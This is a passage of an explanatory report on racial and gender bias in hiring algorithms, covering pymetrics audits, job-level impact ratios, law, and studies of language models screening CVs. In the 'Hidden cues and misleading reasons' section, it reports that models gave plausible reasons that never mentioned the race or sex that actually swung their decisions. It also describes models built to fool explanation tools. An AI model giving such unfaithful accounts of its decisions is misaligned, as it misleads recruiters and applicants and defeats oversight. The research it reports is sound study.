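In 2020 pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit this process. The auditors spent a day with staff, read internal manuals and inspected the source code. They also received eight of the files that data scientists use to build models. One was a blank template and the other seven were from finished projects. Only one file came with the data used to train and test the model.

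The university received the money as a grant, which pymetrics paid in full before it saw the findings. The auditors did not tell the company in advance what tests they would run. They agreed to give it 30 days to fix any problem before they published the problem, but they had the final say over what they wrote.

The auditors found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for men, women and five racial or ethnic groups, and that it used demographic data only for testing. They also tried to trick the system into releasing a biased model by feeding it manipulated data, as a dishonest employer might by having one person play the games 50 times under different names. Every attempt failed because the software either found a model that passed the test or found none and stopped.

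The software would have let a pymetrics data scientist skip the test and upload a biased model. But staff had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed, and the auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard. They also looked at how pymetrics filled in missing game results. The method affected some groups more than others, but not enough to change the outcome of the fairness tests.

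Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that pymetrics had passed the audit. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) still cited the case as an example of "accountable AI done well".

The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predicted job performance or review the company's yearly checks of how its models treated real applicants. Their work is good evidence that pymetrics ran the test it described, but that test used past players rather than the people applying for each job.

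### The same data, job by job

pymetrics later gave its records to independent researchers, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from their paper but not block publication. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022.

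When the researchers pooled all the applications, the tool passed. It recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90. The company's own researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion by the same method.

US guidance applies the four-fifths rule to each job separately, however. An example with two jobs shows why this matters.

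| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the test in each job, disadvantaging Black applicants in Job 1 and White applicants in Job 2, but the totals across both jobs are equal. The high recommendation rate for Black applicants in Job 2 does not help a Black applicant who wanted Job 1.

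Pooling can also hide a disparity by diluting it. Suppose a tool recommends 40 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of White applicants for one job, and 60 percent of both groups for three other jobs of the same size. The impact ratio is 0.67 for the first job but 0.92 when all four jobs are pooled.

Pooling applicants across jobs can even create a disparity that no single job has. Suppose the tool recommends 80 percent of each group's applicants for one job and 40 percent for another. If 80 of 100 White applicants apply for the first job and 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the second, with the rest of each group applying for the other job, the pooled rates are 72 and 48 percent, a ratio of 0.67. A pooled ratio depends on where people apply as well as on how the models score them, so it can hide a disparity as well as create one.

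To count as having an adverse impact, a position in the study had to have an impact ratio below 0.8 and a difference too large to attribute to chance. The researchers measured the role of chance with this formula:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the selection rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 is treated as statistically significant. If the tool recommends 240 of 400 White applicants and 14 of 30 Black applicants for a position, the impact ratio is 0.78, but z is only 1.4, so the position does not count. If it instead recommends 140 of 300 Black applicants, with the same figures for White applicants, the ratio is still 0.78 but z is 3.5, so the position counts.

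Only 772 positions had enough data on Black applicants. Of these, 136, or 17.6 percent, met both conditions. With so many tests, some will come out positive by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a stricter standard that limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 percent. That left 82 positions, or 10.6 percent of the 772.

These positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.9 percent of all the applications Black people made, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5.3 percent of positions had an adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7 percent of the applications Asian people made.

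Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* illustrates the problem with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In the pymetrics data, dilution probably mattered more than such reversals, because only four positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. Milder differences in favour of Black applicants may also have helped hide the problem. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for the 82 positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded, bringing their overall rate to about 60 percent, slightly above the White rate.

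Grouping positions by occupation was enough to hide most of the disparities. The table shows average impact ratios for Black applicants in some of the occupations.

| Occupation | Average impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 13.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 16.7% |
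| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 25.0% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.83 | 41 | 7.3% |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 3.1% |

Among these occupations, only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8, and it had just eight positions.

The researchers found more adverse impact when they grouped applicants by both race and sex. They found that 43.8 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women, and 35.4 percent of Black men's went to positions with an adverse impact on Black men. Part of the increase comes from the method, since a group's ratio is more likely to fall below 0.8 when the group is compared with the most selected of eight groups instead of four.

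### How far the results go

About 60 percent of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this led them to undercount the affected applications and positions. An undercount is likely, since many positions had too little data to test. But the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

The data are also international, with London the most common city. Many of the jobs may fall outside US law, and for those the four-fifths rule is only a benchmark. The researchers did not know how well the models predicted performance or what employers did with the recommendations. They treated "not recommended" as a rejection, which is plausible because positions received an average of 2,404 applications, but some employers may have considered applicants who were not recommended.

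Other ways of hiring can discriminate too. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 percent of positions. That experiment compared callbacks for equally attractive applications, so its 7 percent can't be compared with the 10.6 percent at pymetrics to judge which process is fairer.

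Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). However, Harver had published a more recent audit in *Understanding Your Assessment*, which summarises tests of applications from 2024. The auditing firm BABL AI reviewed the tests in July 2025 for a New York City law. The tool recommended 59.0 percent of Black applicants, a higher share than of any other large racial group, and every impact ratio the audit reported was above 0.9.

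The tool may have improved since 2022, or Black applicants may have applied to different jobs. The published figures again combine all the positions, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right. Harver ran the tests itself, and BABL AI checked its methods and samples of its data. The auditors said they did not certify the model as "bias-free", but Harver tells applicants in its summary that its tools are "fair and unbiased".

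### Rejected by every employer

When many employers buy from one vendor, an applicant who does badly on its test may do badly with all of them. pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. A different model usually scored them each time, but 42 models served more than one employer. Someone who applied to two companies that used the same model received the same score from both.

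Among people who applied to four positions, the tool rejected 10 percent, or roughly 3,600 people, from all four. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8 percent of applicants, only about 3 percent would have been rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from the actual rejection rates of the positions each person chose, and again found more people rejected everywhere than chance would predict. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and the tool rejected 4 percent of them, or about 20 people, from all ten. Most applicants, 84 percent, applied only once.

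Independent decisions did explain the results of Kline's experiment, where employers used different methods. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra rejections come from relying on one vendor. But a difference in the applicants weakens the comparison. Kline's team designed its fictitious applicants to be about equally qualified, while real applicants vary, and separate human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Without an independent measure of the applicants' qualifications, nobody can tell how many of the repeated rejections the vendor caused.

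The researchers could also rerun the decisions, which is impossible with human recruiters. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models and obtained results for 939. Each received recommendations from at least 52 models, but people do not apply for every job. In a simulation where applicants chose among positions related to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

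Discrimination law offers little help to these applicants, because many of them share no protected attribute. They may simply play the games in an unusual way.

### Why debiased models may have failed with real applicants

Nobody has established why models that were supposed to pass the fairness test had an adverse impact in use. The proposed explanations are conjecture, but the vendor could check several of them with data it already has.

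In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead authors, guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. A friend had told her that risk aversion looks different in someone living at the poverty line. She also suspected that many employers' current staff, whose play the models learned to recognise, were not very diverse. Both ideas explain why a model might begin biased, but not why the test on the bias group failed to catch the bias.

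One possible reason is that the bias group differed from the people who applied. Suppose a model recommends 70 percent of bold players and 40 percent of cautious ones. In the bias group, half the Black players and half the White players are bold, so the model recommends 55 percent of each and passes. But if 70 percent of the White applicants for a job are bold and only 20 percent of the Black applicants are, the model will recommend 61 percent of the White applicants and 46 percent of the Black ones, an impact ratio of 0.75. This could happen if an employer recruits Black and White applicants through different colleges or agencies.

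The rule also left little margin for error. If the bias group contained about 2,000 people of each race and a model recommended about half of them, the measured impact ratio could be off by 0.05 by chance. A model that scored 0.82 might have a true ratio of 0.78. The search made such errors more likely because it tested many combinations of measurements on the same people and could select one that scored well on them by luck.

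Some models may have followed a different process. One of the seven finished projects that the 2020 auditors saw had a test that was heavily modified at the client's request, and the auditors said their conclusions did not apply to custom work. The cut-off is a less likely cause, since pymetrics tested its models at the same midpoint as the 2026 study.

Testing each of the 82 positions' models again on the group originally used to check it for bias would narrow down the causes. If a model still passes on that group but fails with applicants, the applicants probably differ from the group. If it fails on a fresh sample of past players, the original test was too easy to pass. pymetrics also said it regularly checked its models on real applicants. If it checked each job separately, it should have flagged many of the same positions, but the 2020 auditors did not examine those checks.

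The pymetrics test did not require knowing who deserved a recommendation, because an impact ratio uses only selection rates. Other fairness tests need that information and can mislead when it is biased. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes work by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination in hiring, where equalising the groups' base rates in the data produced models that looked unbiased. After the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data, a disparity of 10 percentage points remained.

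### What auditors can learn from queries, code and outcomes

An auditor without inside access can send a system invented applicants and compare the scores. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) turns this into a method for examining single decisions. Suppose an applicant scores 48 and the cut-off is 50. The auditor changes only the inputs believed to be proxies for a protected attribute, setting them to values typical of the favoured group, and the score rises to 53. The proxies therefore lowered this applicant's score by five points, which changed the decision.

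Barach tested the method on two public datasets, an income dataset and COMPAS, not on a real hiring tool. In the income data, reviewing the method's top-ranked 5 percent of decisions uncovered 55 percent of the people the proxies had harmed. The study defined harm by changing the same list of proxies, which makes this result less impressive. The method misses any proxy that the auditor did not list. Correcting the flagged decisions also left the impact ratio short of parity, because inputs that Barach had counted as merit still carried information about the protected groups.

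An auditor testing pymetrics would hardly know what to change, because the games do not record names, addresses or hobbies, and any of dozens of measurements might carry a little information about race. The auditor would need game results from many real people of known race. Vendors also seldom let outsiders use hiring software without buying it.

Queries are better at showing that a system is unreliable. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports that in tests of two recruitment platforms, identical CVs received different scores on different attempts. This also complicates Barach's method, since a five-point change means little if the score can move that much when nothing has changed.

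Even auditors with inside access are limited by the material they receive. The Northeastern team had the code but very little data on real applicants, so it could confirm that the safeguards were in place but not what effect they had. Bommasani's team had the outcomes of millions of applications and could find the disparities, but it could not determine their cause because it had not seen how pymetrics developed the models. An audit with both kinds of information could have compared each model's original test with its later results.

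Employers that buy a tool can know as little about it as outsiders do. *Applied and Filtered*, the audit mentioned earlier, examined Barcelona Activa, a public employment service that used a commercial platform to find candidates. The vendor did not disclose how the platform matched or ranked people, and the agency kept no record of who was missing from the search results. Men and women reached the shortlist at nearly equal rates overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's impact ratio was 0.79, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. Since staff chose the search terms and drew up the shortlists by hand, the staff, the platform or both could have caused the gaps.

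Explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME are a poor substitute for access. They feed a model many artificial variations of a person's data, which often look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues fooled these tools by building models that recognised the variations and scored them by something harmless, while scoring real people by race. A vendor would have to cheat deliberately to do this. But even without cheating, an explanation might show that playing a balloon game cautiously lowered someone's score, but not whether caution matters for the job or why it is more common in one group.

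The Northeastern auditors did not need such tools because they had the code and pymetrics used models simple enough to interpret. Disparities appeared later even though the models were transparent.

Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores and see how they do. This would show whether the tool rejects people who would have done well, much as a bank can learn from lending to a few applicants it would normally refuse. If the next stage is only an interview, letting an unsuitable applicant through costs less than making a bad loan.

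### What the law requires

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both disparate treatment, which means treating people differently in employment because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which means applying a neutral employment rule that has unequal results. Since pymetrics left race out of its inputs, the 2026 findings mainly concern disparate impact. An impact ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may be able to show that the test serves a genuine business need, and the question is then whether a less discriminatory test would have served it as well. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether such an alternative existed.

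Federal agencies have since retreated from this area. In April 2024, several of them declared in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing discrimination law applied to automated systems, and warned that black boxes make it hard even for developers to know whether a system is fair. A year later, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The order cannot repeal Title VII, and applicants can still sue, but they rarely have the data to compare selection rates. Barach notes that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a court gave preliminary approval for applicants across the country to jointly bring age discrimination claims over algorithmic screening.

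New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use hiring algorithms to have an independent auditor test them every year and to publish a summary. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Employers must also publish impact ratios, but the law doesn't forbid them to use a tool that scores below 0.8. The city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from many employers, and its worked example appears to combine all the data. An auditor who followed that example could have passed every pymetrics model in the 2026 study.

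*Applied and Filtered* cites research by Wright and colleagues, who found audit reports from only 5 percent of the employers they considered covered by the law. Of the published audits, 96 percent showed passing impact ratios. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide that a tool falls outside it. This freedom also makes the high pass rate hard to interpret, since an employer with a poor result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

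The European Union's AI Act goes further by classifying hiring systems as high-risk and requiring risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but a simplification package agreed in May 2026 delays them until December 2, 2027. The Act sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule.

Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to measure adverse impact for each position. They also want legislators to consider giving researchers a right to hiring data, as European law already does for data from very large online platforms. They fear that their findings will make vendors less willing to share data voluntarily.

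Measuring bias also requires knowing who belongs to which group. European data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, but the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must limit who can see the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Developers may still lack the data, because applicants can decline to state their ethnicity, and pymetrics could ask about race only if the employer agreed.

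## Language models that screen job applicants

Many employers now use large language models to read CVs. Developers train these programs on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then train them further to follow instructions. The employer gives the model a job description and a CV and asks whether to interview the candidate. Even an employer that does not know its applicants' race can test the model for racial bias, by using invented names associated with different races. It can also tell the model not to discriminate, which takes almost no effort. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this instruction seemed to work in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones. They then removed most of the bias by editing the model's internal calculations.

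### The same CV under two names

The test works like the experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications, but a model replaces the recruiter. Two copies of a CV carry different names, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White, or a woman's and a man's. Only pairs in which the model accepts one copy and rejects the other contribute to the gap. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), GPT-3.5 judged 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White candidates.

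Karvonen and Marks used 111 real CVs from the information technology field. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four smaller models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness. Two of the four also told the model not to favour disadvantaged groups.

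In the simple version of the test, the four downloadable models had racial gaps of less than 2 points, in line with two studies from 2023 that had found such warnings effective. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from the careers pages of Meta or General Motors. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. With the Meta description, the three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Averaged over the four warnings, the largest gap was 12 points, but some individual combinations of model, company and warning reached 15. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

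Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the gap under the Meta description disappeared. It came back when the prompt also required strict selection.

The simple test may have looked reassuring partly because the downloadable models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates, so few were close to rejection. If a name adds two points to a CV's score out of 100, it changes the decision only for CVs just below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 40 and 1 percent of CVs score between 38 and 40, the name changes 1 percent of decisions. If the cut-off is 70 and 10 percent score between 68 and 70, it changes 10 percent. The same bias is therefore easier to detect when the cut-off is stricter. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Gemma-3 27B became biased while still accepting 83 percent of candidates.

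Further evidence suggests that names matter most in close decisions. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of CVs in which one candidate clearly had more of the required qualifications. Models failed to pick the better candidate at similar rates whatever the candidates' race and sex. Differences between groups appeared when candidates were equally qualified.

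### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Some earlier studies found the opposite bias. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had three models rank equally qualified candidates for a range of jobs, producing about 9 million data points, according to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026). *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the models ranked white names higher in 85 percent of comparisons. These were embedding models, which turn a job advert and a CV into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. This task differs from answering yes or no under a written warning against bias.

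Bias also varies with a model's release date. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same test, without any warning about bias. GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, favoured White candidates and men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no significant racial gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. One model is weak evidence about 2023 models in general, but OpenAI's models went from favouring White candidates to favouring Black candidates to favouring neither, which makes the trend more credible.

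Castleman and colleagues also found that most models picked White men least often from equally qualified pairs, while GPT-5 was nearly even. They suggest that training meant to reduce bias may have overcorrected. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona partly tested this idea in *Monocultural Biases* (2026) by comparing ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On average, post-training moved decisions slightly towards Black applicants, but two models accounted for nearly all of the shift. Overcorrection may therefore explain the behaviour of some models but not all. When Karvonen and Marks deleted the company's language about diversity from the Meta description, the gaps stayed about the same, so such language does not explain them.

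Whether a model shows bias can also depend on what it is asked. Gao and colleagues found no model from 2024 or later that significantly favoured men for interviews. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries. All five, including GPT-4o-mini (released in July 2024), gave higher average figures for the male version of a CV, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was large enough to detect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

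The wording of a job advert can shift the bias in either direction. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small models, stating each candidate's race or sex outright. Adverts with words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores, and adverts asking for "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-White candidates. So the consistent preference for Black and female candidates that Karvonen and Marks found may not hold for other models or other employers' wording.

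*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) tested four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. Names that signalled race, ethnicity or Indian caste made little or no difference, and most of the significant differences came from Nemotron. This is encouraging, but the models were comparing CVs with clearly stated qualifications, and a name probably matters less there than when a model is given a page about company culture and told to accept only the best tenth. Neither this study nor Gao's, whose newest model dates from April 2026, covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

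### Hidden cues and misleading reasons

Removing names would not have been enough. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous CVs. Some CVs listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Differences in prestige or other qualities might explain this gap, but a correction that the researchers had built from unrelated texts about Black and White people also reduced it, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

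The models' written reasons gave no sign of the bias. The researchers examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision changed when the name and pronouns changed, but the reasoning never cited race or sex. The true share of such decisions in which the reasoning cites either is therefore probably below 5 percent.

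One of these CVs described an electrical engineering graduate with about 20 years of experience, mostly in military IT. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview and cited transferable skills in its reasoning. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the candidate, and its reasoning listed the military background and lack of modern technology experience as weaknesses. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one version.

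Other researchers have found similar mismatches. Castleman and colleagues describe models that rated two candidates as equally qualified and then chose one for "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. Roy and colleagues found that decisions often did not match the reasons given for them. A recruiter therefore cannot rule out bias by reading a model's explanation, however detailed.

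A single changed decision is weak evidence of bias, though, as with the recruitment platforms that gave identical CVs different scores. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the wording or layout of CVs while keeping the qualifications the same, and six small models changed between 28.5 and 45.6 percent of their comparisons between two candidates. Another name from the same racial group might also have changed Baker's result. To show that race matters, an auditor needs many pairs in which the changes mostly go the same way.

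### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, which it recalculates layer by layer before it answers. Earlier research had found that many concepts correspond to a direction, which is a combination of these numbers that rises or falls with the concept. Karvonen and Marks used this finding to neutralise race and sex in four steps, applied separately to each attribute and each layer.

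1. They ran texts about Black people and texts about White people through the model and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other to find the direction that separates the groups. They divided each number in the result by its usual variation, so that numbers that always vary widely would not dominate, and scaled the whole to a length of one.
3. They measured where each group's average lay along this direction and took the midpoint.
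4. When the model read a CV, they moved the activations for every word to that midpoint.

If v is a list of activations, u is the direction and b is the midpoint, the edited list for one attribute is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. For example, a tiny model might have only two activations, which vary equally. If their averages are (4, 1) for texts about White people and (2, 1) for texts about Black people, the groups differ only in the first number, and its midpoint is 3. Activations of (4.2, 5) from one CV and (1.9, 5) from another would both become (3, 5). The second number, which might reflect experience, stays the same.

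Karvonen and Marks found the directions using texts about invented situations such as credit decisions, but the correction also worked on real CVs. It usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5 points, including in the college test. They contrast this with an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which removed about half of the racial bias from two small models and worked poorly when the prompt was reworded.

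The table shows two possible drawbacks. The first is a lower score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The second is a change in the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
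| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but for Gemma-3 12B that cannot be the full explanation. Half the CVs carry each group's names, so if the gap is 12 points, raising the less favoured group to the level of the other raises the average by only 6. Even if race and sex each had a 12-point gap, closing both this way would add only 12 points, but Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5. The edit must have made the model more lenient for some other reason. Mistral's rate fell by almost 7 points, which suggests that it became fairer mainly by rejecting more of the candidates it had favoured. Critics of fair machine learning object to this "levelling down".

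The method requires access to the model's weights and activations. An employer that sends CVs to a commercial model over the internet has neither, so only the developer could make the edit. Someone must also choose the attribute in advance and collect texts that differ in that attribute. Karvonen and Marks did this for two races and two sexes, but did not check whether the edit changed how the models treated older or disabled applicants.

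### Asking a model to forget what it has read

Warning a model against discrimination can have side effects even when it reduces the gap between groups. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 65 decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters. Each scenario came in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, plus a blind version that mentioned neither. The researchers measured how much the models' answers to the eight versions differed from their answers to the blind one.

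They used log-odds, a scale on which 0 means "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A shift of 1.34 raises a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 79 percent, and a shift of 5.46 raises it to more than 99 percent. The table gives the average distance from the blind answer.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and sex | 2.49 | 4.64 |
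| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people. Yet every instruction moved the answers further from those the model would have given without the person's race or sex. For example, if a model would approve a loan with a probability of 50 percent without that information, but approves it with a probability of 90 percent for every group after the instruction, the groups are equal but the decision has still changed. In one scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men of every race. When the researchers asked it to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race and sex, it favoured women by a larger margin.

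People cannot undo knowledge either, but a model can ask a fresh copy of itself that has never seen the information. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool to do this. The copy cannot respond to words that the first model has removed, and the models mostly accepted the copy's answer. But they used the tool in at most 35 percent of cases and sometimes removed too little. When told to ignore race and sex, GPT-4.1 never mentioned either to its copy, but it left in gendered pronouns a third of the time. It could also miss a college name, so how well blinding works depends on how well the model edits the text first. The midpoint method does not depend on spotting such clues.

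### When reducing one bias increases another

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried four debiasing methods on ten models. Each time they targeted stereotypes about race, sex, religion or professions, and then measured all four. They used StereoSet, a test that compares how likely a model finds a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype, and an irrelevant one. The overall score is

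coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of examples in which the model rates one of the two relevant sentences above the irrelevant one. S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype, and 50 is ideal. A model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If debiasing lowers S to 52 but also lowers coherence to 75, the score is still 72, because the model's worse language ability offsets its reduced stereotyping.

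The score for the targeted attribute improved significantly in only 20.6 percent of cases. Scores for the other attributes got significantly worse in 31.5 percent. Correcting for race, for example, lowered the score for professions by an average of 3.2 points. This likely happens because models do not store these concepts separately. Texts about religion often mention ethnicity and the roles of men and women, so changing how a model represents one changes the others.

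These figures may overstate the problem for newer methods. All ten models were small, and critics have questioned whether StereoSet's examples measure harmful stereotypes. Two of the four methods removed a direction entirely instead of moving activations to a midpoint, and Karvonen and Marks found in early trials that complete removal left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

A method can also work for one attribute and backfire for another. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) split the activations of the model Gemma-2-9B into thousands of simpler components, called features, and switched some off. They chose features either by how much each one affected the answer or by how consistently it appeared alongside a given group or level of education.

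Switching off the features with the greatest effect reduced stereotypes linking professions to sex by 6 percent and to race by 34 percent. Applying the same approach to education raised bias by 75.5 percent. The researchers had prompted the model for the education level of people in various professions, and after the change it gave "bachelor's degree" far too often, whatever the job. The second way of choosing features cut education bias by 31 percent but raised racial bias by 3 percent.

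The difference arises partly because the study defined bias differently for education than for race and sex. Its ideal model would link each profession equally to every race and sex, but match US labour statistics on education. Matching those statistics requires real knowledge, some of which seems to have been in the features that Shan and Mueller removed. The averages also hid differences between professions, as the racial correction reduced stereotypes about engineers and sheriffs but increased them for janitors and carpenters.

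Age bias can grow even when no one is trying to correct another bias. In the study by Bone and colleagues, post-training lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 points compared with younger ones, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. One, Granite 4, went from no age gap to a gap of 10 points. The same training also made the models rely more on qualifications, and abandoning it would lose that improvement. The researchers examined the intermediate stages of training only for Olmo 3, whose age bias came from the stage in which the model learns from example answers.

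Post-training also made the models agree with one another more. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would probably reject rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent, with 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones. Most of the extra agreement came from qualifications rather than age, but an applicant rejected by one employer's model would still have less chance with the next, as happened to some people who played the pymetrics games.

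### Stereotypes that survive debiasing

Debiasing word embeddings mostly hid the bias, as Birhane's encyclopedia entry noted. A 2019 study by Gonen and Goldberg, which Chand and colleagues cite, found that after correction for gender, the words no longer differed along the gender direction, but those with similar stereotypes were still close together. If "nurse" and "receptionist" remain neighbours, software can still group them and treat them alike. Moving activations to a midpoint could leave similar traces, since it changes only one direction for each attribute.

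Models that pass direct questions about prejudice can still fail indirect ones. Keita and colleagues cite Bai and others, who found that such models relied on stereotypes when comparing two candidates. They also cite Hofmann and others, who found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English, and that fairness instructions only hid bias on the surface. Sun and colleagues, whom Shan and Mueller cite, proposed as a mechanism that training a model to avoid the subject of race can make it less likely to recognise when race is relevant, and so less likely to apply what it has learned about fairness.

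Side effects are not inevitable, however. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) borrows exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model checks its own answer for a stereotype, considers why the stereotype may be wrong and replaces it with something based on evidence. On three models, this kind of revision reduced bias more than 11 existing methods did on average, without harming the models' reasoning. It also reduced bias on attributes that the examples had not covered, by up to 14.8 points. The tests used standard questions about stereotypes, so they do not show whether revision would close the gaps in a realistic hiring prompt. If a model's stated reasons never mention race, its answer may contain nothing to revise.

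### Recruiters who follow the model, and models that learn from models

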